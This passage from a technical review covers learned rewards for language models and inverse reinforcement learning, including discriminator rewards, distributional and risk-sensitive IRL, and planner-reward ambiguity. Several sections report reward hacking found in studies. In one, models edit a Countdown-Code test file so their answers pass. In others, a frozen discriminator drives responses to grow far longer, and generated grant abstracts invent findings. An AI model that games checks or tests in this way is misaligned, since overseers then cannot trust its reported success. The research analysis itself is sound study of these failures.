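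On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 31% accuracy when the labels ignored the final answers and 56% when the labels took them into account. Adding the corrupted responses hardly changed accuracy, but it made the reward better at picking the best of several responses.

Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as working without an external verifier. That is accurate for the reward, but the labels come from comparing the final answer with a known correct one, just as a verifier does on GSM8K. This requires answers short enough to match, which excludes poems and proposals.

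### One score for a response, or one for every token

R-AIRL's discriminator can score any token, given the text up to that point. If $D_t$ is its estimated probability that the text is a positive example, the score is $\log D_t-\log(1-D_t)$. Fanconi and colleagues compared three versions, which score only the last token (sparse), every 15th token (interval) or every token (dense). These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

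| Model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.6% |

They also tested the three models on MMLU-Pro, which has difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and on MedReason's medical questions. The best version of R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine settings, and so did the sparse version alone. Its gains were 14 to 16 points on GSM8K but less than 2 points elsewhere, within the margin of error. The researchers counted sparse scoring as the best of the three versions in seven settings. Training with a verifier beat the best of the three by 1 to 5 points in every setting.

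More detailed feedback made training worse, but these experiments don't test whether dense rewards improve credit assignment, because R-AIRL averages the token scores over each response and then gives every token in it the same advantage. The three versions differ only in how they calculate the response's overall score. The sparse version uses the discriminator's score for the finished response, while the dense version averages in scores for partial responses. Those early scores are unreliable because right and wrong attempts often begin the same way. The training labels also count every token of a wrong attempt as negative, including any correct steps before the mistake.

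These labels make the token scores more like values than rewards. If 70% of the training responses that begin a certain way are positive, the best possible $D_t$ at that point is 0.7, and the score is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the next token is a mistake after which only 20% are positive, the score falls to −1.39. The drop of about 2.2 measures the damage, much as an advantage would. Over a whole response, these changes add up to the last score minus the first. A natural version to test would use the changes as the reward. It would rank responses to the same prompt almost as the sparse version does, while also showing which tokens mattered.

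Fanconi and colleagues used drops in reward to locate errors. They took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one number or operator in each, and checked whether the largest drop came near the change. With Llama-3.1-8B and interval scoring, it came within seven tokens in 86.1% of cases. Chance would give about 56%, because interval scores come in blocks of 15 tokens. With dense scoring, the largest drop came within seven tokens in 80.6% of cases, against 33% by chance, and within one token in 65.8%, against 12% by chance. Dense scoring therefore locates errors more precisely, although it is less reliable for training. The inserted errors were similar to those in the discriminator's training data, though, so the learner's own mistakes may be harder to find.

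The reward also helped choose among responses after training, when there is no expert answer to match. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 tests. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the dense model that had collapsed, which still scored below SFT. Better evidence comes from rewards trained with other models, often on other datasets, which improved the choice among Qwen2.5-7B's responses in all 18 combinations, by 2 to 13 points.

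### A discriminator larger than the learner

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses neither expert reasoning nor answer matching. In its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the discriminator is a separate language model that takes the question and one answer as input, but never the learner's reasoning. The learner's only reward is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a reference answer. Because the discriminator is separate, it can be much larger than the learner.

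They tested RAL on three tasks that have verifiers, but did not use the verifiers to train it. The first task was multiplying four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, the learner writes its Countdown solution into a program and could cheat by editing the test file. The third was working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. The figures for Countdown-Code are average rewards, with 0.2 given for a well-formed wrong answer. The other figures are accuracies.

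| Task | SFT | Verifier | RAL, discriminator the learner's size | RAL, larger discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| Countdown-Code | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Molecular formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

With larger discriminators, RAL matched the verifier within the margin of error on the first two tasks and clearly beat it on the third. Bou and colleagues suggest that RAL did better on the third because it can still learn when all of the learner's attempts at a question are wrong. A verifier gives those attempts the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them. A discriminator also gives one score per answer, but its scores can differ between wrong answers. It might give 0.4 to a formula that is off by one atom and 0.1 to one that is off by ten, which rewards the learner for getting closer. In the experiments, the discriminator's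 scores did tend to be higher for answers with smaller errors.

The comparison with SFT is of limited use because the reference answers contain no reasoning. The SFT models therefore had to answer directly, while RAL's learners could reason at length first. SFT's 0.5% on multiplication mostly reflects how hard it is to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. SFT beat every other method by a wide margin on molecular formulas, which were evidently easier to produce directly.

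The discriminator was given more than reference answers. Its prompt for Countdown-Code states the rules of the puzzle, and its prompt for multiplication states that reference answers are exact products. A 32-billion-parameter model given these rules can partly check an answer itself. RAL also trained for longer than the runs with a verifier. The results show that a capable model can turn a stated rule and some examples into a good reward, but they are weaker evidence that it could learn the rule from examples alone.

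A test with research abstracts comes closer to that. The learner had to write a plausible abstract on any subject, and only the discriminator received the references, which were all biomedical. After training, nearly all of the learner's abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied as at the start. For comparison, Bou and colleagues used a fixed discriminator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they told about the biomedical references. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters.

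The last experiment used grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A 32-billion-parameter learner, trained with a 235-billion-parameter discriminator, wrote abstracts for real titles. Evaluators saw a real abstract beside a generated one and had to pick out the generated one. People who had or were pursuing a biomedical PhD were wrong 55% of the time for RAL, slightly worse than chance, compared with 44% for the same model before training and 21% to 37% for three frontier models. A panel of five language models was wrong less often, at 35% for RAL and at most 4% for the untrained learner, SFT and the frontier models.

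These figures measure resemblance, which can be very different from quality in grant proposals. The learner received only a title, so it invented any preliminary findings in its abstracts, and the reward encourages inventions that look real. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the learner and the discriminator actual results.

### A reward with eight named features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) instead uses a simple discriminator. Its method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers: its helpfulness and harmlessness as rated by another language model, its length, and how much of it concerns each of several topics. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. As with the taxi drivers' 22 weights, a researcher can inspect the weights to see what raises the reward. The reward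 depends only on the eight numbers, so bullet points, for example, can't raise it unless they change one of them.

GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, each for adults or for children, so the model was not imitating humans, despite the paper's title. Another language model compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Qwen2.5-3B. Excluding ties, SFT won 79.0% of these comparisons, SFT followed by PARED won 85.8%, and PARED without SFT won 72.1%. Using the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward after SFT gave 73.8%, so learning how to combine the features seemed worthwhile. But Gemma 3-4B did better with the simple average (75.9%) than with PARED (61.8%).

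PARED normally refits the discriminator as the learner changes. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. The growth follows from the weights in the adult reward, which are 2.57 on length, measured in units of 2,048 tokens, and 2.75 on its square. Leaving aside interactions with other features, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the odds of being classified as expert by more than ten. Length had been useful for recognising the experts' responses, but the reward kept rising as responses grew far longer than the demonstrations. By the end, it scored the learner's response above an expert's about 92% of the time, while the win rate was only 58.1%. With refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens.

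Removing length from the features worked almost as well. The win rate was 84.6% with refitting and 83.7% without. PARED also no longer needed SFT first, since it reached the same 84.6% starting from the original model. But the language model that judged the responses may favour longer ones, which would inflate the win rate of a reward that ignores length.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in a much larger discriminator. Its method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small model to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone, using a discriminator that learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's. After about 300 steps with a frozen discriminator, the student produced responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training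 stayed stable for thousands of steps.

Continually retraining the reward keeps the learner from exploiting its flaws, but the resulting reward is closer to GAIL's discriminator than to a reusable reward. R-AIRL's reward did transfer to other models, but only for choosing among 16 finished responses, which gives a model far less opportunity to exploit the reward's flaws than training does.

### Multiplying by a verifier

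Some tasks have a verifier that captures only part of what people want. A program can pass every test after a complete rewrite that its owner no longer recognises. Damani and colleagues therefore multiply the two signals in a method called VARL:

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer passes the verifier}]\times D$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks, and a correct answer earns more the more human it looks. The product also needs no weight to balance the two signals.

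Using $D$ rather than the more common $\log D$ matters here because a wrong answer earns 0. If $D$ is 0.3 for a correct answer, that answer earns 0.3, whereas $\log D$ would give it −1.2, less than a wrong answer earns.

In a bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training with the verifier alone, but its edits stayed as small as those of human programmers. The model trained with the verifier alone tended to rewrite the code from scratch, despite instructions not to. In story writing, a language model served as the verifier by comparing each story with a human one. Training on its judgments alone produced slightly more wins than VARL, but over half of the resulting stories were ominous in tone, compared with about 10% of human stories.

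Multiplying the verifier's and discriminator's signals also discouraged cheating. On Countdown-Code, training with the flawed verifier led the model to edit the test file in more than 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. VARL reduced this to 1%, although a tenth of its demonstrations contained the same cheat. Cheating rose briefly early in training, presumably until it was common enough for the discriminator to recognise it as a sign that the model had written the answer. Adding the signals worked much worse, because a cheating answer could still get the verifier's part of the reward.

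### Where the results conflict

| Method | Data | Scores | Verifier | Compared with SFT | Compared with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | Expert reasoning and answers that can be matched | One per response, per 15 tokens or per token | No, but labels depend on matching answers | Better in 7 of 9 settings | 1 to 5 points worse |
| RARO | Expert answers | One per pair of answers | No | Better | 3 to 10 points worse |
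| RAL | Expert answers and a description of the task | One per answer | No | Better on 2 of 3 checkable tasks | Equal on 2, better on 1 |
| PARED | Demonstrations and a choice of features | One per response | No | Better if run after SFT | Not tested |
| GAD | A teacher's responses | One per response | No | Slightly better | Not tested |
| VARL | Demonstrations | One per response | Yes | More accurate | Similar accuracy, more human style |

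The sharpest disagreement is about whether a discriminator alone can teach correctness. Damani and colleagues found that it could not. Without the verifier, their model made small, human-looking edits that were no more likely to fix the bug, and its accuracy on Countdown-Code barely improved. They concluded that style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness. But RAL, which was also trained on Countdown-Code without a verifier, did as well as training with one.

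The size of the discriminator can't be the whole explanation, since RAL scored well above SFT even with a discriminator no larger than the learner. RAL's discriminator had the rules in its prompt and received only the arithmetic expression and a note of whether the test file had changed, whereas VARL's had to find both in the submitted files. Bou and colleagues also ran their reference answers through a checker and discarded any that failed, whereas VARL's reference answers included cheats. The learners were also different models. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

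Adversarial training may not be necessary. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced GAD's discriminator with a single round of DPO. Each pair set the teacher's response, as the preferred one, against a response the student had written before any training. This matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 settings and was ten times faster. GAD's advantage over SFT was also small. GPT-4o gave a 14-billion-parameter student an average score of 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD, and gave the teacher 51.7.

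DPO did much worse on maths. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9% on DeepMath after three rounds of DPO, compared with 44.2% before any training and 57.5% with RARO. DPO probably taught the model not to reason, because the expert answers it was trained to prefer contained no reasoning. In chat, the teacher's response contains everything the student has to produce, so a fixed set of comparisons may be enough. A learned reward seems more valuable when the student has to discover steps that the examples leave out.

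## What do distributional methods recover that others miss?

Most of the rewards described so far give each action one number, and the learner tries to maximise the expected total. This total doesn't show how much outcomes vary, which many experts care about. A commuter may prefer a road that always takes 30 minutes to one that takes 20 or 40, although the averages are equal.

Researchers use "distributional" for three different things. A Bayesian posterior describes uncertainty about a fixed reward, and REMORA's probabilities over progress levels describe similar uncertainty about a fixed amount of progress. With a random reward, the task itself gives different rewards for the same action in the same state, and collecting more data doesn't change that. A return distribution describes the total reward over a whole trajectory, which can vary because of random rewards, random transitions or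 the policy's random choices, so returns can be widely spread even when rewards are fixed.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Either action ends the task, so its reward is the return. Both have an expected return of 1, so a method that compares only expected returns can't explain why an expert always chooses the safe action.

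Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does separate them. It is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(v)\,dv$$

Here $F_Z(z)$ is the probability that the return $Z$ is at most $z$, and the quantile $F_Z^{-1}(v)$ is the level that a fraction $v$ of returns do not exceed. With $\alpha$ at 50%, the safe action has a CVaR of 1 and the risky one a CVaR of 0. CVaR is one of the distortion risk measures, which average the quantiles using weights chosen in advance.

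First-order stochastic dominance compares distributions without choosing weights. One distribution dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed every threshold, so anyone who prefers more to less would find it at least as good, whatever their attitude to risk. Neither action dominates here, because the safe one is more likely to exceed 0.5 and the risky one is more likely to exceed 1.5.

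We can measure how far an expert $E$ is from dominating a learner $\pi$:

$$L=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[F_E(z)-F_\pi(z)\big]_+dz=\int_0^1\big[F_\pi^{-1}(v)-F_E^{-1}(v)\big]_+dv$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero. If the expert plays safe and the learner takes the risk, the learner's quantiles are 1 higher than the expert's throughout the top half, so the violation is 0.5 even though the difference in means is zero.

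### Inferring an attitude to risk

Early work on risk-sensitive IRL kept the reward deterministic and tried to infer how the expert weighs uncertain outcomes. Majumdar and colleagues posed the problem in 2017, and *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended their method. The expert in this model considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected result under any of them. If the set allows the bad outcome of the gamble to have a probability between 40% and 60%, the worst case leaves a 40% chance of the good outcome, so the gamble is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the expert plays safe. A set containing only the true probabilities makes the expert risk-neutral, and a larger set makes the expert more cautious. The algorithm infers the set from behaviour, along with the costs if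 those are also unknown.

Singh and colleagues inferred the risk preferences of ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. A minute of driving from each person was enough to infer styles ranging from risk-neutral to highly cautious. The fitted models predicted the driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also infers risk-preference parameters, using gradient descent, and tests the method on a grid world and a ride-sharing problem based on real data.

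Other researchers wanted to imitate cautious behaviour without identifying its cause. *RAIL* (2017) adds CVaR to GAIL's objective. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this objective compares the learner's bad outcomes with the expert's average ones, so it ignores how cautious the expert was. Their version compares both the learner's mean and its CVaR with the expert's. They also proved that when two occupancy measures are a distance $\delta$ apart, their CVaRs can differ by $\delta/\alpha$, which is $20\delta$ for the worst 5% of outcomes.

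Their experiment on CartPole, a pole-balancing task to which they added noise, shows that a policy can come close to the expert's average return and still do much worse in its worst episodes. GAIL's mean return was 296, compared with the expert's 333, but its mean over the worst 30% of episodes was 109, compared with 294 for the expert. The risk-sensitive version raised GAIL's figures to 319 and 208. It used 100 demonstrations, partly because only the worst episodes provide information about the tail of the return distribution.

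Even when the reward is known, an expert's choices may reveal little about the expert's attitude to risk. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) describes this attitude with a utility function $U$, which rises with the return, and assumes that the expert maximises the expected value of $U$. In the example above, we can set $U(0)=0$ and $U(2)=2$. An expert who plays safe could then have any $U(1)$ between 1 and 2. If the gamble instead paid 2 with a probability of 70%, its expected utility would be 1.4, so an expert with $U(1)=1.2$ would accept it and one with $U(1)=1.6$ would refuse, though both played safe before.

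Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can lead to entirely wrong predictions when either the transitions or the rewards change. They also show that knowing the expert's best policies in every possible environment would determine the utility function uniquely. No one can observe that much, but the result suggests that demonstrations from several environments should help. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) does this for experts who use CVaR by designing new environments to observe them in. Lazzati and Metelli left learning the reward and the utility together for future work.

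### A distribution for every reward

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the reward is deterministic. Their method, DistIRL, learns a probability distribution $q(r\mid s,a)$ for the reward of each state-action pair. A neural network outputs the parameters of that distribution, such as a mean and a standard deviation, and for a skewed distribution also a measure of its asymmetry. Training uses only recorded demonstrations and repeats three updates:

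1. A critic learns 200 quantiles of the return after each state and action. For the 10% quantile, the loss penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low, so the estimate settles where about a tenth of returns fall below it.
2. The policy becomes noisily rational, with a risk measure of the return in place of the Q-value. The main experiments use CVaR at 5%.
3. The reward distribution changes to reduce the dominance violation. The algorithm samples rewards along the expert's and learner's trajectories, adds them up, sorts each set of returns and compares them rank by rank. In the safe-and-risky example, the sorted returns could be 1 and 1 for the expert and 0 and 2 for the learner. The positive gaps are 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

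The reward objective is

$$\min_q\;L(\pi,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $L$ is the dominance violation and $p_0$ is a prior over rewards. To derive it, Wu and colleagues treat $\exp(-L)$ as the likelihood of the demonstrations, up to a constant. This is called an energy-based model, and it gives a high likelihood to rewards with a small violation. Variational inference then approximates the posterior.

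This derivation blurs two of the three meanings of "distributional". It treats $q$ as a posterior, but the algorithm draws a new reward at every step, as if the reward were random. The likelihood is also unusual because $L$ compares two distributions and does not grow with the number of demonstrations. With an ordinary likelihood, ten times as many demonstrations would make the posterior much narrower, but here they only make the estimate of $L$ more precise. It seems best to interpret $q$ as a model of a random reward, with a penalty for departing from the prior.

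### Where the caution comes from

Dominance is an odd requirement for a cautious expert, who gives up some of the best outcomes to avoid risk. In the example, the true reward has a violation of 0.5 when the learner takes the risky action. If that action always gave a reward of 0.5, the violation would be zero. The loss is therefore lower for a false reward, with a lower mean and no variance, than for the true one. Once the learner also chooses the safe action, both rewards have a violation of zero, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart.

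The policy update has a similar problem. In the original objective, the learner is trained to maximise the violation and the reward is trained to minimise it. Under the true reward, gambling gives a violation of 0.5 and playing safe gives 0, so apart from an entropy bonus this objective favours gambling. Wu and colleagues found it intractable, because the quantiles at which the learner is ahead of the expert are unknown, and replaced it with a fixed distortion risk measure. They justify this by proving that a distribution which scores at least as well as another on every such measure also dominates it. But a single measure can reverse the decision, as CVaR does here by favouring the safe action. DistIRL's preference for the safe action therefore comes from the researcher's choice of risk measure, not from the dominance criterion.

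Wu and colleagues also prove that training approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the reward no longer improve the reward objective. The average squared gradient of the objective shrinks towards zero, and halving the bound on this average takes about four times as many iterations. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a fixed risk measure, an exact solution to each policy step and a gradient whose bias is at most proportional to the critic's error.

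A stationary point need not be a good reward, however. Giving every state-action pair the same reward distribution is the distributional equivalent of a constant reward, and it produces zero violation when episodes have equal length. If that distribution is also the prior, the penalty is zero too, so a reward that ignores the demonstrations perfectly solves the reward objective. Training seems to avoid this in practice, perhaps because comparisons between finite samples show some violation even when the underlying distributions are equal, which favours rewards that put the expert clearly ahead. But the theorem does not rule it out, and Wu and colleagues say they do not claim to recover a unique true reward.

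### Lower pay or dislike of variation?

The first experiment used a 25-square grid with two goals on the right. The reward at the top goal followed a normal distribution with a mean and variance of 1, while the reward at the bottom goal varied less. Wu and colleagues trained a risk-averse agent and recorded ten trajectories, nine of which went to the bottom goal. DistIRL found both goals and assigned a high variance to the top one. Bayesian IRL recovered the means reasonably well but missed the variance, as expected of a method that models a fixed reward.

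Ten trips without recorded rewards can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation of a goal's reward, because the agent's choices depend on only one combination of the two. For a normal distribution, CVaR at 5% is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, so a top goal with a mean and standard deviation of 1 is worth 1 − 2.06 = −1.06 to this agent. If the bottom goal always gives a reward of 1, a noisily rational agent goes to the top goal on 11% of trips. It would behave the same if the top goal always gave a reward of −1.06.

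The version of DistIRL that the convergence theorem covers can't remove this ambiguity. It applies the risk measure separately at each step, so a random reward affects behaviour only through its risk-adjusted value. If the risk measure stays the same, replacing every random reward with a deterministic reward of that value leaves every policy unchanged in every environment. No number of demonstrations could therefore reveal the variance.

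The practical algorithm applies CVaR to the whole return, which makes the two explanations easier to distinguish because independent random rewards partly average out over time. The total of four draws from the top goal's distribution would have a CVaR of −0.13, while four certain rewards of −1.06 would add up to −4.25. An expert who avoids a gamble once but accepts it when it is repeated therefore shows a dislike of variation. Trips to a single goal provide little evidence of this kind, so the method's assumptions and prior probably determined much of what it recovered in the gridworld.

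Even repeated gambles are informative only if the assumed risk measure is right. Suppose we know that the top goal's mean is 1 and that the agent values it at −1.06. If the agent averages the worst 5% of outcomes (CVaR at 5%), the goal's standard deviation must be 1. If it averages the worst 50%, the standard deviation must be about 2.6. No standard deviation fits a risk-neutral agent, because it would value the goal at its mean.

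Wu and colleagues tested how the choice of risk measure affects imitation of a risk-averse expert on HalfCheetah. DistIRL scored 3,540 with CVaR at 5%, 3,384 at 50% and 2,851 at 90%, which is nearly risk-neutral. It scored 445 with a strongly risk-seeking measure. DistIRL can therefore still imitate the expert when the measure is moderately wrong, but a researcher without access to the true reward couldn't use these scores to choose a measure. Learning the measure from demonstrations remains future work.

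### Dopamine and simulated robots

An experiment on mice offers a partial check on the learned distributions. A camera recorded the mice as they explored an arena freely, and earlier researchers had divided their behaviour into short units such as grooming or sniffing. The recordings also included dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain. Wu and colleagues treated the current unit as the state and the next one as the action, with ten states and ten actions, and analysed 159 sequences. They used DistIRL to learn rewards from the behaviour and compared these rewards with the dopamine levels.

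With a skewed reward distribution, the average learned reward had a correlation of around 0.3 with average dopamine, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Symmetric and deterministic rewards gave lower correlations. The skewed distributions were also closer in shape to the dopamine fluctuations than the distributions from Bayesian IRL were.

Wu and colleagues suggest that behaviour alone can reveal details such as the variability of dopamine release. The correlation between average learned reward and average dopamine gives some support for a link between the two, but the match in the shape of their distributions is weaker evidence. They chose a skewed family of distributions because earlier studies had found dopamine signals to be skewed, so part of the match came from that choice. Behaviour also does not determine the scale of a reward, so the distance between the reward and dopamine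 distributions depends on how one scales them. Dopamine is also only an indirect measure of reward.

For the robot experiments, Wu and colleagues added rare penalties to three simulated tasks. HalfCheetah, for example, lost 70 points with a probability of 10% at each step when it ran too fast. The experts learned to maximise CVaR, and each method received ten demonstrations. These are the average scores:

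| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL, normally distributed rewards | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| DistIRL, quantile rewards | 3,294 | 747 | 1,211 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline maximum-likelihood IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

DistIRL's HalfCheetah score of 3,469 conflicts with the 3,540 reported for the same settings in the tests of different risk measures. The higher score and its margin of error are identical to the expert's, so one of the tables may contain a copying mistake. With either score, DistIRL came close to the expert on all three tasks. With only three demonstrations, it still scored 3,502 on HalfCheetah and 893 on Hopper, but 1,144 on Walker2d.

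The comparison favours DistIRL because it was the only method in the table given a risk-averse objective. ValueDICE, an offline imitation method, and the maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues both maximise expected return. The latter also relied on a world model trained on data from risk-neutral behaviour. Behaviour cloning has neither of these disadvantages, so DistIRL's much better result on Hopper is probably the most convincing in the table.

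On the standard tasks, which have deterministic rewards, DistIRL scored slightly higher than the maximum-likelihood method on Hopper and about 370 points higher on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it scored 7,779 against 11,231, but the maximum-likelihood method had used extra data, and DistIRL reached 11,239 with the same amount. Modelling the reward as random therefore seems to do little harm when the reward is deterministic.

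Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a version of HalfCheetah with skewed random rewards. The scores are scaled so that the worst variant gets 0 and the best gets 1:

| Reward | Critic | Reward loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Quantiles | Dominance | 1.00 |
| Random | Mean only | Dominance | 0.67 |
| Random | Mean only | Mean matching | 0.33 |
| Random | Quantiles | Mean matching | 0.22 |
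| Deterministic | Mean only | Mean matching | 0.22 |
| Deterministic | Quantiles | Mean matching | 0.00 |

The dominance loss made the largest difference. Learning quantiles helped when the method used that loss and hurt otherwise, although the score of 0.67 varied widely between runs. The table does not include a deterministic reward trained with the dominance loss, which would show whether a random reward helps the learner at all. This variant is possible because returns can vary even when rewards are fixed. If the goal is a cautious policy, a deterministic reward that includes the expert's dislike of variation might work as well.

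### Matching the returns without explaining them

When the reward is known, a learner can copy the expert's whole return distribution without working out why the expert prefers it. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure success by the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between the two distributions' quantiles. For the safe and risky actions, this distance is 1, twice the dominance violation, because it also counts the lower half of the quantiles, where the expert's returns are higher. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the means differ by at most $\epsilon$ and the CVaRs by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$.

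Policies that consider only the current state are not flexible enough to match the expert's return distribution. Suppose a coin toss pays 0 or 2, after which the expert chooses between the safe and the risky action. The expert plays safe after losing the toss and gambles after winning it. A learner that ignores the toss can match the expert's occupancy measure exactly by gambling half the time. Both earn 2 on average, but the expert never ends with less than 1, while the learner ends with 0 one time in eight. The Wasserstein distance between their returns is 0.5.

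People seem to behave like this expert. In their earlier study, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 participants from their lab what they would do in a small task with money as the reward. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned.

The remedy is to let the policy depend on the reward collected so far, as well as on the state and the time step. Lazzati and Metelli prove that some policy of this kind always matches the expert's return distribution exactly. Since the number of possible totals can be enormous, they round each reward to a multiple of $\theta$, which adds an error of at most $\theta$ times the number of steps. They propose two algorithms:

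- RS-BC is behaviour cloning with the rounded total added to the state. It counts how often the expert took each action at each combination of state, time step and total.
- RS-KT needs to know the transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's return distribution from the demonstrations, then uses a linear programme to find a policy whose returns are as close to it as possible.

RS-KT uses the expert's actions only through the returns they produce, so the number of demonstrations it needs depends only on the number of steps and the desired accuracy, not on the number of states or actions. The guarantee for RS-BC requires more demonstrations as the task grows.

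They tested both algorithms on 50 small random tasks with experts who took past events into account. With 10,000 demonstrations, the average distance from the expert's returns was 0.005 for RS-BC, 0.011 for RS-KT and 0.068 for ordinary behaviour cloning, which barely improved after the first 300. When the expert considered only the current state, ordinary cloning was slightly better than either. In larger tasks with 300 states, RS-BC's error stayed at about 0.17 even with 10,000 demonstrations. They did not run RS-KT on these tasks because its linear programme was too slow, but its target return distribution was already within 0.04 of the expert's after 300 demonstrations.

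If the reward is unknown, the learner has to match the expert's return distribution under every possible reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a manageable number of demonstrations contains enough information to do this when the transition probabilities are known, but they have no practical algorithm for finding the policy. For now, matching return distributions is mainly useful when the reward is something easy to measure, such as money, and we want to learn how much risk the expert accepted to get it.

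### Quantiles that don't affect the loss

A method can also have a distributional critic without learning about risk. *RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) builds on IQ-Learn, so its reward is deterministic and follows from the Q-function. Its critic outputs quantiles of the return, but the method averages them to get the Q-value.

RIZE's other change is to the penalty on the reward:

$$c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_E\big[(r-\lambda_E)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(r-\lambda_\pi)^2\big]\Big)$$

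RIZE's penalty pulls rewards for the expert's behaviour towards a target $\lambda_E$ and rewards for the learner's towards $\lambda_\pi$. Some earlier methods fixed these targets at 1 and −1. RIZE keeps moving each target towards the current average reward, so the penalty mostly limits how much rewards vary within each group.

RIZE reached the expert's level on Humanoid with three demonstrations, while IQ-Learn and two methods with fixed targets did not. The published comparison shows only the best quarter of episodes, so it is better evidence of what the learner can do than of how reliably it does it. In a separate test on Ant, adapting both targets worked better than adapting only one or neither.

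Karimi and Ebadzadeh say that the quantiles capture richer information about returns, but both the training loss and the policy update use only the quantiles' average. Quantiles of 1 and 1 give the same loss as quantiles of 0 and 2, so the objective doesn't train the critic to match the true spread of returns. The extra outputs may still make training easier, as a larger network sometimes does. Their ablation doesn't test this, since every variant changes the penalty and none replaces the quantile critic with an ordinary one.

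## What happens when the demonstrator errs or knows something the model leaves out?

Every method so far assumes a rule for how the expert turns a reward into behaviour, such as noisily rational choice. Real experts also plan badly, hold false beliefs and notice things that nobody records. Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed rule and how the expert really chooses "misspecification". It can make the recovered reward wrong even when the model fits every demonstration.

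### Behaviour as a planner plus a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an expert's reward and way of choosing can't both be learned from the same demonstrations without further assumptions. They split an expert into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the expert's skill, biases and blind spots. Demonstrations reveal only the resulting policy, $p(R)=\pi$.

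Suppose a driver always takes a free road and never the toll road beside it. At least four pairs of planner and reward explain this:

- The planner picks the best option, and the reward penalises tolls.
- The planner picks the worst option, and the reward favours tolls.
- The planner picks the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever this driver does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner ignores the reward and always takes the free road, and the reward is zero.

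The second pair is the first with both signs flipped, and we can flip the signs for any planner. If we define $-p$ by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$, then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$. Watching the driver in a second environment can show which reward is right if our model of the expert is correct, but it can't distinguish these two pairs, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment.

Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two pairs in the list come close to that limit, since each is the policy plus a few lines of code. A realistic pair also has to specify the driver's biases in detail, which probably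 makes it longer. A preference for simplicity would then favour an explanation in which the driver wants nothing, or wants exactly what they already do.

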